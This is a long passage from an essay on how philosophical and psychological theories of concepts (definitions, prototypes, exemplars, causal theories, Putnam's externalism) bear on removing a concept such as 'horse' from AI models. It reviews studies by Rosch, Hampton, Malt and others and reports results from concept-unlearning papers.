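Philosophers still dispute whether Suits's definition of games succeeds. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position* argues that Suits found no feature common to all games, and that Wittgenstein objected only to the belief that every definition must state an essence. Hurka would accept a few counterexamples if the definition picks out something unified and close to what people mean by "game". That is reasonable in a theory of why games are valuable, but when a concept is being removed from a model, any mismatch between the definition and what people mean could be an error. For example, it is hard to say what goal the rules of ring-a-ring-a-roses make more difficult. If Suits's definition excludes it, a model with "games" in his sense removed could still draw it, and many users would call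 that a leak.

Most other concepts don't have a candidate definition as good as Suits's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of knowledge, which philosophers traditionally defined as justified true belief. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a belief that is true and, it seems, justified, but most people would deny that she knows the time. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the definition in 1963, and philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement after dozens of papers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree on definitions for some ordinary concepts, such as "bachelor" and "sister", and for some in logic and mathematics, but apparently for no concept of philosophical importance. Defenders of the theory point out that scientists also disagree, and that nobody gives up on science for that reason. The comparison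 is weak, because scientists agree about far more. Even if philosophers find these definitions later, a developer needs one now.

Psychologists add that people recognize typical members of a category faster than atypical ones, which a list of conditions for membership does not explain. A defender of definitions can answer that people may identify birds, for example, by how they look, even if something else makes them birds.

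Objections from vague cases are harder to answer. There seems to be no exact number of hairs that separates bald people from the rest, and "horse" has borderline cases in pictures, such as a centaur or a brown smudge on a distant hill. Some defenders of the theory say a sharp line exists but nobody knows where it is. Others allow the definition itself to be vague, so that "black cat" is exactly as vague as "black" and "cat" together. The first reply keeps membership all-or-nothing but doesn't help a person labelling pictures decide whether the smudge is a horse. The second seems more plausible, but it gives up the claim that a definition settles every case.

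### Stipulating what the target word means

A developer can avoid much of this by announcing what the word will mean. Wittgenstein accepts that people can draw a boundary around "game" for a special purpose, although nobody has drawn one for ordinary use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls an announced meaning of this kind a stipulative definition, which gives a term a meaning without any commitment to how people used it before. A descriptive definition, by contrast, has to fit existing usage.

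Stipulation works well for a named person. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand the deletion of their own personal data, so the developer can stipulate that the name refers to whoever made the request. This covers her other names and excludes strangers who share one, as removal for privacy requires. Stipulation is harder when there is nobody to point to. Shawver's *Aphorism 76-80 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* reprints a discussion of the name "Moses", which people explain by various stories without having decided how many of the stories would have to be true of the man. Even with a living person, stipulation settles only who the target is, and someone still has to decide which facts count as hers.

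A definition also works for a listed chemical. A chemist can define the nerve agent sarin by its molecular structure, which covers the substance under its military code name, GB, and excludes every pesticide in the same chemical family. The definition also excludes any molecule that differs by a few atoms, even if it is just as deadly, but a developer can add that molecule to the list.

"Violence" is different. If the developer defines it as one person deliberately injuring another, the definition includes boxing, which Amara and colleagues want a model to keep after it loses "fight". Adding "without consent" excludes boxing, but it also excludes a duel between willing opponents. Neither version covers a picture of a street after a bombing that shows nobody injuring anyone, and both cover a painting of a martyrdom. Wittgenstein compares sharpening a concept to drawing a crisp outline over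 a blurred patch of colour. If the patch is only slightly blurred, some outlines clearly fit better than others. If the colours simply run together, a circle fits as well as a rectangle, and he thinks anyone who looks for definitions in ethics or aesthetics is in this position.

He may exaggerate, since film classifiers apply written rules about violence. But those rules have to fit what viewers already regard as violent, so they don't simply stipulate what the word means. If a user complains that the model still shows violence, the developer can't settle the complaint by pointing to the definition, as he could with sarin. The people who request the removal may also not know in advance what they want. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, someone asks a companion to teach the children a game, and the companion teaches them to gamble with dice. The first person protests that he didn't mean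 that sort of game, although he may not have thought of dice when he asked.

### From the definition to the model

Even a perfect definition determines only which things should go, not where in the model to find whatever produces them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is no obvious way to turn an open-ended target such as Spider-Man into a task for an algorithm. Removing the identified copyrighted images could leave photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, while removing everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would destroy far too much. The paper also describes CommonCanvas, an image generator whose makers used no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but which can still draw him because it learned from personal photographs in which he appears.

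A language model that can define a concept may not store the concept as a definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts and found that they gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time, but did much worse when they had to classify, produce or edit examples of the concepts they had just defined. A procedure that made a model unable to recite the definition might therefore leave its use of the concept unchanged.

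The clearest evidence of the gap comes from a concept with an undisputed definition, beginning with the letter S. Researchers look for such concepts with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's internal numbers as many units, only a few of which are active at once. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a unit that appears to represent this concept, because it is active on most tokens that begin with S. On a sample prompt, it responded to every such token except "short", for which a unit specific to that word represented the first letter instead. The likely cause is that training favours having few active units, and one unit can represent both the word and its first letter. Switching off the main unit would therefore remove the concept with an arbitrary exception. *SAEBench* (2025) describes the same fault and says such a unit may miss an arbitrary 5 per cent of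 the tokens it should cover. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports worse cases, in which the best units for a letter responded to only 9 to 70 per cent of its tokens and no other unit covered the rest.

The definition does help researchers label examples. These studies all check the units against a simple classifier trained on tokens labelled by their first letter, and this classifier often succeeds where the main unit fails. But a procedure that learns from labelled examples has only the examples, which may fit several definitions. *conservative concept* gives the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, which fit "odd numbers", "primes between 3 and 19" and "only these four numbers". The essay favours a simple rule that admits as little as possible beyond the examples. If removal relied on a rule that narrow, learned from pictures of ordinary horses,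 it could easily miss the hairless horse, while a broader rule might include the donkey.

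## Concepts as resemblance to prototypes or remembered examples

Wittgenstein pointed to overlapping resemblances among games, and in the 1970s psychologists began to measure such resemblances. Their work led to two theories of concepts. In prototype theory, a person's concept of a horse is a summary of what horses are usually like, called a prototype, and an animal counts as a horse if it is similar enough to that summary. In exemplar theory, the concept consists of particular horses the person remembers, called exemplars, and an animal counts as a horse if it is similar enough to those. Neither theory requires a feature that all horses share, so a three-legged horse can still count as a horse. But "similar enough" has no fixed meaning, so a developer who wants a boundary for removal has to define it.

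### Good and bad examples

Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, had 209 students rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, such as fruit, tools and furniture. A rating of 1 meant a very good example, and 7 meant a very poor one or not a member at all. Her instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese a less doggy one, regardless of which the student would rather own. The students agreed closely. When Rosch divided them at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or more in every category, with 1 being perfect agreement.

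Such ratings measure typicality, or how good an example of its category people judge a member to be. In a 1973 study, Rosch found that they predicted how long people took to judge sentences such as "A robin is a bird". People are generally faster with typical members. In another of her experiments, people judged whether two patches of colour matched. Giving them the colour's name beforehand helped them with good examples of the colour and hindered them with poor ones. A category name seems to bring to mind something close to a typical member, which is a poor guide to atypical ones.

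In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) studied what makes a member of a category typical. They gave 400 students ninety seconds per item to list the features of things like cars, oranges and chairs, covering twenty members of each of six categories. A feature earned one point for every member of the category that had it, and each member's score was the total for its features, so members that shared many features with the rest scored highly. The members' ranking by this score correlated with their ranking by typicality at between 0.84 and 0.94.

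Four of the categories had only one feature common to all twenty members, and two had none. The one for fruit was "you eat it", which is also true of other foods. The five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that definitions seem plausible because people who hear "vehicle" think of cars and trucks, which have a lot in common, and forget less typical ones such as elevators. The list of vehicles also included horses, in sixteenth place, just below sleds, but someone who asked a model to forget vehicles would probably not mean horses.

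"Horse" is a narrower category than "vehicle", and its members have more in common. Rosch and Mervis found the same pattern in narrower categories such as cars, chairs and lamps, using pictures of the objects. The more typical chairs also shared fewer features with sofas, stools and cushions, so typicality depends partly on neighbouring categories.

These are only correlations, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories. One was a series of six letter strings, the first three of which were JXPHM, XPHMQ and PHMQB. Each string dropped the first letter of the one before and added a new letter at the end, so no letter occurred in all six. After students had learned to tell these strings from another set, they recognized the two middle strings in 560 milliseconds on average and the two outermost in 692, and they rated the middle ones as better examples. In another experiment, the strings in a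 set resembled one another equally but shared different numbers of letters with a contrasting set. Students took 909 milliseconds over the strings with the least overlap and 1,125 over those with the most.

### Disputed members

A low typicality rating doesn't show that anyone doubts whether the item belongs to the category, so McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked about membership directly. Thirty students answered yes or no for each of 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, then did so again in a second session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends, and many changed their answers between sessions. *Concepts Don't Work That Way* reports that they changed their answers 22 per cent of the time on intermediate items, against less than 3 per cent on the clearest members and non-members, so carelessness can't explain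 the changes.

In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) explains both typicality and these disputes with one mechanism. A person judges how similar an item is to the prototype and accepts it if the similarity exceeds a cut-off. Answers are unstable for items near the cut-off because small changes in mood or perspective push them across it. Hampton tested this on 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's pairs. With a correction for differences between the lists, typicality ratings accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in how many people accepted an item.

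Among the exceptions, people rated whales and seals as better examples of fish than their membership decisions would suggest, but accepted tomatoes as fruit more readily than their ratings would suggest. Knowledge of biology seems to affect membership decisions more than typicality ratings. Hampton thinks people may weigh the same features differently for the two questions. This is possible, but a theory that lets the weights change with the question is harder to test.

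Telling the people who label pictures what the removal is for may not reduce disputes. Hampton describes a study that gave some participants an elaborate scenario for their decisions and others none, and both groups disagreed equally often about borderline cases.

### When a chair is furniture but a car seat is not

On the classical theory, anything that belongs to a category also belongs to every broader category containing it, so if every clock is furniture and Big Ben is a clock, Big Ben is furniture. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, found that people don't reason this way. Of the 15 students who said that a clock is a kind of furniture, 14 said that Big Ben is a clock but isn't furniture. All 15 who counted mirrors as furniture said that a car's wing mirror is a mirror but isn't furniture, and 10 out of 20 answered the same way about a car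 seat, calling it a chair but not furniture.

Across two experiments, with 20 and 22 students, about a fifth of the relevant answers were inconsistent in this way, as when a student agreed that an object was a chair and that chairs are furniture, but denied that the object was furniture. Hampton chose the objects to produce this effect, so that figure doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary life. The students didn't revise their general statements after seeing the counterexamples. Hampton concludes that "a chair is furniture" means something like "chairs are typically furniture".

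To test whether "clock" simply has two senses, one for household objects and one for anything that tells the time, Hampton looked at the students who did not break the chain. If they were using the household sense, they should have denied that the disputed object was a clock at all. At most about half of the disputed objects showed that pattern. Resemblance better explains the rest. A car seat resembles a chair because it has a back and people sit on it, and chairs resemble other furniture because they have legs and stand in homes. These shared features differ, so a car seat may have little in common with furniture.

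Saha and colleagues' rule and Dai and colleagues' method both rely on a tree of concepts. This works if concepts are definitions, because anything that meets a concept's definition also meets the definitions of the concepts above it. But if concepts are prototypes, some of the resemblance can be lost at each link, and a thing may barely resemble a concept several links up. In a tree that placed clocks under furniture, for example, a request to remove furniture would also remove Big Ben from pictures of London.

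### Remembered examples

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an exemplar theory in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky later extended it into the generalized context model. In this model, a person who meets a new item x compares it with every remembered member of each category. The similarity between x and a remembered item y is

s(x, y) = e^(−c·d(x, y))

Here d is the distance between the two items. In a simple version, it is the sum of their differences on each feature, weighted by how much attention the person pays to that feature. The number c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the choice is between horse and donkey, the probability of the answer "horse" is

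Σ s(x, horses) / [Σ s(x, horses) + Σ s(x, donkeys)]

where each sum runs over the remembered animals of that kind. A prototype version of the model replaces each sum with a single similarity, to the average horse or the average donkey.

The two versions can disagree about an outlier. Suppose someone tells horses from donkeys only by shoulder height and remembers three donkeys and four horses, one of them a miniature horse. The person now meets another miniature horse, 78 cm tall. The heights in the table are invented, and c is 0.1 per centimetre.

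| Remembered animal | Height | Distance from the new animal | Similarity to the new animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 165 cm | 87 cm | 0.0002 |
| horse | 160 cm | 82 cm | 0.0003 |
| horse | 155 cm | 77 cm | 0.0005 |
| miniature horse | 80 cm | 2 cm | 0.8187 |
| donkey | 120 cm | 42 cm | 0.0150 |
| donkey | 110 cm | 32 cm | 0.0408 |
| donkey | 100 cm | 22 cm | 0.1108 |

The similarities add up to about 0.820 for the horses and 0.167 for the donkeys, so the exemplar rule gives "horse" a probability of 83 per cent. The prototype rule gives it only 5 per cent, because the miniature horse is 62 cm shorter than the average horse (140 cm) but only 32 cm shorter than the average donkey (110 cm). Hampton's cut-off can't admit the miniature horse without also admitting all three donkeys, which are only 20, 30 and 40 cm from the average horse.

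The exemplar rule succeeds only because the earlier miniature horse is in memory. Without it, the rule would give "horse" less than 1 per cent. A forget set of ordinary horses therefore doesn't cover miniature ones, though a single example may cover others that look very much like it.

In the example, the donkeys' heights lie between those of miniature and ordinary horses, so no single cutoff in height separates donkeys from horses. This counts against prototype theory, but the theory would do better with more features. Donkeys have longer ears than horses, so someone who noticed the ears could tell the two apart at any height. Hampton accepts that there would be excellent evidence against prototypes if one everyday category often fell between members of another on the features people actually use, but knew of no direct evidence that this happens. Experiments have supported both prototype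 theory and the theory that people rely on remembered examples, with results that depend on the category and on how much experience people have of it. People probably use both summaries and particular memories.

### The horse list and the cut-off

The table applies both theories to the test items. The entries are judgements about what the theories imply, not experimental results.

| Test item | Similarity to a prototype | Similarity to remembered examples |
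|---|---|---|
| steed | goes | goes |
| mare, foal | the mare goes, and the foal goes unless the cut-off is strict | both go |
| the animal a jockey rides | goes if it is a horse, stays if it is a camel | goes if it is a horse, stays if it is a camel |
| three-legged horse | goes at most cut-offs | goes |
| hairless horse | near the cut-off | goes if the examples include one like it, otherwise uncertain |
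| donkey | near the cut-off | stays if the examples include donkeys to compare it with |
| seahorse | stays | stays |
| rocking horse | goes if only shape counts, stays if being alive counts | uncertain, unless the examples include toys to compare it with |

Hampton's participants disagreed about whether a seahorse is really a fish, but it is easy to tell from a horse because it resembles one only in the shape of its head. The hairless horse and the donkey are harder to tell apart, since a loose similarity cut-off removes both and a strict one keeps both. Separating them requires extra information, such as a higher weight for ears or a comparison with known donkeys.

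Resemblance also gives a different answer from the definition by species. Hampton reports a study in which people heard about an animal that was born to two zebras but looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra. Some may have believed that a diet could change an animal's nature, so the result doesn't prove that ancestry is irrelevant to them. But users of an image generator would probably describe a picture of this animal as a horse.

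Resemblance is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a cut-off, and neither theory provides a correct one. The choice depends on how much harm leaks and over-removal would each do. A developer who wants no sexual images may accept a loose cut-off that also removes some pictures of swimmers, while one who removes a painter's style needs a stricter cut-off to protect other painters. All-or-nothing scoring hides this choice. Reporting the share of viewers who still see the target would fit a graded concept better.

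The right cut-off also varies between concepts. In an experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips, people imagined a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. More people found the object similar to the quarter than to the pizza, but more said it was a pizza. Rips took this as evidence that categories aren't based on similarity. Hampton replies that people set a stricter cut-off for coins because coins vary little in size, while pizzas vary a lot. If that is right, a removal procedure shouldn't use the same cut-off for every target word.

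### What a forget set averages away

The linear edit described earlier works much like a prototype rule, with the target word's embedding as the prototype and the cosine as the similarity measure. The cut-off is the amount of change needed to stop the horse from appearing.

Training on a forget set of many examples looks more like exemplar theory, but the first small training step is not. In Kim and colleagues' approximation, the forget set affects another text only through the product of their gradients, and the forget set's gradient is an average over all its examples. Products of this kind have the property that

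a·x + b·x = (a + b)·x

so comparing x with each example and adding up the results is the same as comparing it once with their sum. One hairless horse among 800 ordinary ones hardly changes that sum.

The exemplar rule gives an unusual example far more influence, because similarity falls exponentially with distance. In the table of heights, it would take more than 2,000 ordinary horses to equal the contribution of the one miniature horse. A model may still learn from an unusual example, because training takes many steps and a network isn't linear. But the procedure may not treat a few outliers in a forget set as separate cases, so a developer may have to include many of them or give them extra weight.

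### Odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, found typicality effects even for odd numbers, a category one would not expect to be graded. People rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although they knew that both are odd and that a number can't be odd to a degree. Typicality therefore need not reflect degree of membership. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, conclude from this that a category can have a prototype even if people don't regard it as graded.

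This undermines any argument that infers vague boundaries directly from Rosch's ratings. Hampton accepts that prototype theory doesn't cover concepts with explicit definitions. For example, a woman is a grandmother if she is the mother of a parent, though white hair and baking make her a typical one. The case for graded boundaries has to rest on direct questions about membership. When McCloskey and Glucksberg asked students such questions, the students disagreed with one another and with their own earlier answers.

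The category of horses seems sharply bounded, more like odd numbers than furniture, since hardly anyone hesitates over whether a real animal is a horse. Hampton's explanation is that a category can have a prototype and still look sharply bounded if its features go together so reliably that almost nothing falls in between. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, for example, birds were clearly separate from other animals in both category membership and typicality. An image generator can fill gaps that are almost empty in nature, because it can draw an animal at any point between a horse and a donkey. A category that is easy to apply to real animals may therefore be hard to apply to generated pictures.

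### Pet fish

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised a different problem in 1981. A guppy is neither a typical pet, like a dog, nor a typical fish, like a trout, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Suppose prototypes give every item a degree of membership between 0 and 1. In fuzzy logic, the logic of such degrees, the usual rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two numbers. A guppy that scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish can then score only 0.3 as a pet fish, which is far too low.

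Hampton, in *The combination of prototype concepts*, addresses how word meanings combine. For the guppy, he proposes combining the features of the two concepts instead of their scores. People start with the features of both, drop those that conflict, such as being cuddly or being eaten, and add what they know about real pet fish, such as the bowl. This is plausible, but the last step depends on knowledge that neither prototype contains. *Concepts and Categorization* gives the example of a "trout flashlight", which is presumably a flashlight for catching trout, though fishing in the dark isn't a typical feature of either trout or flashlights.

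The objection matters for removal whenever the target is a phrase. A developer who wants to remove pet fish can't just look for things typical of both pets and fish, because that would miss guppies. Combining concepts also doesn't always narrow them. In one of Hampton's studies, people counted chess as a sport that is also a game, but not as a sport. A developer who used their answers would remove chess when asked to remove "sports that are games" but keep it when asked to remove "sports", even though the second request should cover everything the first does.

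### Regions in a space of features

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors represents resemblance geometrically, using conceptual spaces. Each dimension of the space is a feature, such as height or colour, and each object is a point. Gärdenfors proposes that most natural concepts are convex regions: if two points belong to the concept, so does every point on the straight line between them. Assigning each point to its nearest prototype by straight-line distance always produces convex regions.

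Whether a concept is convex depends on the dimensions used. With height alone, the concept of a horse in the earlier example isn't convex, because donkeys fall between the miniature horse and the other horses in height. With ear length relative to the head as a second dimension, the points between a miniature horse and a tall one are ponies with short ears, and the donkeys lie off to one side.

Researchers also look for regions like these in the internal numbers of AI models. If Gärdenfors is right about horses, and the chosen dimensions are the right ones, a developer could test a removal by choosing two pictures that the model can no longer produce, such as a Shetland pony and a racehorse, and asking the model for animals between them. If a horse still appeared, the removal would be incomplete, which tests of the two ends alone would have missed.

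## Concepts as explanatory theories and as reference to a kind

Resemblance depends on which features count, and neither prototypes nor remembered examples explain why a mane should count for more than a saddle. In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin proposed that causal beliefs determine which features matter and hold a concept together. Psychologists call this view the theory-theory, because it treats a concept as something like a small scientific theory. They argued that resemblance alone can't hold a concept together, since plums and lawnmowers share countless features, such as weighing less than a tonne and being unable to hear, yet nobody has a concept that covers just those two.

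On this view, the concept of a horse includes beliefs about horses, for example that they have horse parents, that this ancestry gives them hooves and manes, and that their long legs make them fast. People classify a thing by finding the concept that best explains it. In Murphy and Medin's example, a man jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. Few people include this in their prototype of a drunk, but drunkenness would explain it, so onlookers conclude that he is drunk.

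In *Similarity and Categorization*, Hampton compares the move from classifying things by resemblance to classifying them by explanation with progress in medicine. Doctors first group patients by their symptoms, so a patient with only some of them is a borderline case. Once doctors discover the cause, such as an infection, that cause defines the disease, and any remaining doubt is about whether a particular patient has the infection. Similarly, a hairless horse is a borderline case if appearance makes an animal a horse, but it is clearly a horse if having horse parents is what matters.

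People rarely know the causes in any detail. They usually believe that something inside every horse, its essence, makes it a horse and gives it its usual features, but they can't say what that essence is. Medin and Rips, in *Concepts and Categories*, call this belief an "IOU for a theory". In one experiment, people who had learned made-up categories still believed that each had a defining feature, although no feature was common to all its members. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks the evidence supports a weaker claim, that people expect each typical feature to have some cause, but not necessarily the same one. Medin and Rips disagree with each other about this. The question matters for removal because an animal either has a single hidden cause or lacks it, but could have only some of several causes. If there are several, a mule, which has a horse for a mother and a donkey for a father,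 might be a borderline horse.

### Raccoons, insects and pizzas

In a study Frank Keil published in 1989, children heard how a raccoon was turned into an animal that looked exactly like a skunk. According to the video journal JoVE, the raccoon ended up black with a white stripe and had implanted glands that made it smell like a skunk. When Keil asked which animal it was, five-year-olds often said a skunk, while nine-year-olds nearly always said a raccoon. But when the story was about a manufactured object, such as a tyre that someone makes into a shoe, children of all ages tended to accept that it had become something else. Older children apparently believe that an animal's kind, unlike an object's, depends on something surgery can't change.

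Lance Rips devised several cases in which adults' judgements of membership and resemblance differ, including the disc halfway between a coin and a pizza. In another case, an environmental accident made a bird-like creature look like an insect. People found it more similar to an insect, but thought it slightly more likely to be a bird. If membership depended only on resemblance to a prototype, they should have thought it more likely to be an insect.

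A later experiment by Rips and a colleague used daily temperatures at two places. If a town's days are either freezing or hot, a mild day is close to the town's average but almost never occurs there. People judged how typical a temperature was by its distance from the average, but judged where it probably came from by how often each place had it. This counts against prototypes more than against remembered examples, since someone who remembered the days would also notice that almost none were mild.

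Hampton objects that these cases are unusual. The disc has no properties except its size, and people heard nothing about the insect-like creature's organs or genes. Each question also implied that there was a correct answer, which a defender of prototypes would deny. His own experiments used invented objects and varied whether they met the supposed real conditions for membership and whether they looked like members. One device protected picnickers from falling acorns and either had or lacked the domed shape of an umbrella. He expected shape to matter only when an object partly met the conditions. Across four versions of the experiment, nearly every superficial feature affected people's judgments, even of objects that clearly met or clearly failed the conditions. This is the study in which only a third of people called the altered offspring of two zebras a zebra.

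The results for Keil's raccoon and Hampton's zebra seem to conflict, perhaps because people don't see surgery on an adult animal and a special diet during its growth as equally deep changes. Together they suggest that causal beliefs strongly affect membership and that looks affect it too. If causal beliefs set the boundary for removal, a request to forget skunks doesn't cover Keil's raccoon. An image generator could then correctly answer a prompt for the raccoon with a picture that every viewer would call a skunk. Few developers would accept that, so the theory-theory gives a worse boundary for pictures than for animals.

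If a concept consists of causal beliefs, it overlaps with the other concepts those beliefs involve. The usual explanation of a mule mentions horses, so a language model that had lost everything it knew about horses could no longer explain what a mule is. A developer who wants to keep the concept of a mule intact has to leave some knowledge of horses in the model.

### Twin Earth

The theory-theory still places concepts in people's heads. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nothing in a speaker's head is enough to determine what a word applies to. Putnam (1973) imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid people call "water" is a different compound from H₂O, with a long formula that he shortens to XYZ. It fills the lakes and falls as rain, and at normal temperatures nobody could tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets,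 then correct themselves when they analysed the liquid.

Putnam (1975) concludes in *The meaning of 'meaning'* that XYZ is not water. He develops the argument by going back to 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could then have had exactly the same thoughts about the liquid, yet the first man's word applied to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. On this account, people use a word such as "water" or "horse" for certain samples around them, and it applies to whatever is of the same kind as those samples, even if no one can yet say what makes something that kind. This view, externalism, is now so widely held that the philosopher Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now."

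According to Putnam, speakers do have a stereotype in their heads, a conventional idea of a normal member of the kind. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give his example of tigers, whose stereotype includes stripes although nothing in the meaning of "tiger" requires them. A stereotype is much like a prototype, except that membership in the kind doesn't depend on it.

Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. As Sacramento State's *Putnam* sets out the argument, his concept of an elm was identical to his concept of a beech, but the two words have different extensions, so his concept can't have determined those extensions. He could still talk about elms because other people can identify them. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour, and suggests that every community has some words whose criteria only a few of its members know.

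On this view, "forget elms" covers every elm and no beech, and a developer can make the request without being able to recognize either. But the removal procedure needs a botanist's knowledge to separate the two. Suppose an image generator draws the same vague tree for both words. A forget set made from its own pictures of "elm", like the one Wang and colleagues made for their targets, would then remove the beech as well. Adding photographs that a botanist had labelled "beech" to the retain set would supply the distinction, but the model had never learned it, so the procedure would have to teach the model about beeches to make it forget only elms.

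Deferring to experts also doesn't always produce a single boundary. Biologists disagree about whether Przewalski's horse, a wild horse from Mongolia, belongs to the same species as domestic horses. Medin and Rips add that biologists reject the idea that species have essences, and that the idea fits chemical kinds such as gold much better. But even everyday words for chemicals may not match scientific categories, and Michael Weisberg's *Water is not H2O* criticizes philosophers for assuming a simple match.

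### What people call water

In *Water Is Not H2O*, Malt (1994) used four experiments with 159 undergraduates to test the assumption that people call a liquid water because of its H₂O. If the assumption were right, the liquids people call water should be the ones they believe contain the most H₂O. But they judged tea to be 91 per cent H₂O and salt water only 83 per cent, even though they call only the salt water "water" (figures from the study, as reported by Tobia, Newman and Knobe in *Water is and is not H2O*). A liquid's use, location and source also seemed to affect whether people called it water.

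A defender of Putnam can reply that people say "tea" because it is the more informative word, not because they think the cup contains something other than water with a little flavouring. This explains the tea example fairly well. Malt herself concludes only that "water" may have a strict sense, limited to H₂O, and a looser one, in common use, that covers mixtures.

Tobia and colleagues tested the Twin Earth thought experiment on 600 people, who read a story about water, gold or tigers. They analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. When the Twin Earth version looked just like ours but had a different inner nature, people chose among three statements as follows.

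| Story | It is one | It is not one | In one sense it is, in another it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Putnam's answer, in the middle column, was not the most popular for any of the three. People may have chosen the last statement partly because it was a compromise. To check, Tobia and colleagues had another 182 people rate its two halves separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the thing looked the same, the averages were 4.73 for "is" and 4.39 for "is not", both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

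These results don't refute Putnam if his claim is about what "water" really refers to, since most people could be wrong about that. They matter more for removal, because a developer is trying to remove what somebody meant by a word. Tobia and colleagues expect the sense of the word to vary with the situation. A chemist who asks for 12 millilitres of water presumably wants H₂O, while a mother who tells her child not to play in the water would object to XYZ too. A developer removing a nerve agent needs the chemist's sense. The mother's sense fits better if someone wants no horses in any picture, because an animal that merely looks like a horse is as unwelcome as a real one.

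### Fodor's atoms

Jerry Fodor went further than Putnam and held that most concepts expressed by a single word have no internal structure, a view called conceptual atomism. On this view, the concept of a horse is a single mental symbol, and it is about horses because horses cause people to use it. A cow on a dark night may also cause them to use it, but only by mistake. Fodor counts this as a mistake because cows would not cause people to use the symbol if horses didn't, whereas horses would still do so even if cows never did.

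The extension is again all horses and nothing else, but atomism changes what it would take to lose the concept. Knowledge about manes, hooves and jockeys is not part of the concept, so a model could lose any of it and keep the concept, provided that some internal item still responded to horses in the right way. To remove the concept, a developer would have to disable that item. The sparse-autoencoder unit described earlier for words beginning with S would not qualify as such an item, because it did not respond to "short" and so lacked the dependable link with its category that Fodor's account requires.

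In experiments, people recognize a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin. Atomism has trouble explaining this because it treats a concept as a symbol without parts. Laurence and Margolis propose a compromise in which the concept is an atom with several kinds of structure linked to it. A prototype could then explain quick recognition, and a causal theory could explain more careful judgements. This seems the most sensible proposal, but it means a removal procedure could destroy one linked structure and leave the others working.

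### Gödel and Schmidt

For people's names, the rival to the reference view is the description theory, which philosophers usually credit to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. It holds that a name abbreviates a description, or a cluster of them, and refers to whoever fits. This would explain how someone can learn something from being told that George Orwell was Eric Blair, because the two names would abbreviate different descriptions. In notes for students, Sanson asks them to compare Putnam's examples with those that Saul Kripke used against this theory.

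Kripke's best-known case, from lectures he gave in 1970, concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Most people who know Gödel's name know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an unknown man called Schmidt proved it, and that Gödel published Schmidt's manuscript as his own. "The man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" then describes Schmidt. If the name were short for this description, everyone who said "Gödel" would have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks they would plainly have been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

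Kripke adds that people can refer to someone without knowing any description that fits only that person. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" can still ask who Feynman was. On Kripke's account, someone gives a person a name, other people learn it from those who already use it, and each new speaker means to refer to the same person as before. The name refers to the person at the start of this chain. In 2004 Edouard Machery and three colleagues reported that students in Hong Kong agreed with Kripke's judgement about Gödel less often than American students did.

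### A person as a set of facts

Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, define a concept in a way that looks much like a description theory. They write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). The concept of Harry Potter is the set of all triplets in which he appears as subject or object. After removal, no answer may complete one of these triplets unless the prompt already contained it. For example, if someone asks who defeated Voldemort, the model must not answer "Harry Potter". The definition does not cover skills, such as how to make a bomb.

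Nobody can check this for every possible prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues use two tests. In one, the model must fill in the person's name where it has been blanked out of a text about them. In the other, the model gets the name and a relation, such as "studied at", and must supply the missing fact. Their method also has two parts. In the first, the model lists triplets about the target, the original model is used to filter them, and training then makes the factual half of each sentence improbable. The second applies the same kind of training to whole passages that the original model wrote about the target.

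They removed knowledge of 30 real people, one person at a time. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, an open language model, as percentages of the questions it had answered correctly before removal.

| Procedure | Target's name, given facts | Target's facts, given name | Other people's names | Other people's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in-context unlearning (changes only the prompt) | 22.6 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 84.4 |
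| gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| triplets only | 80.1 | 23.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 |
| passages only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 33.1 |
| triplets and passages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 |

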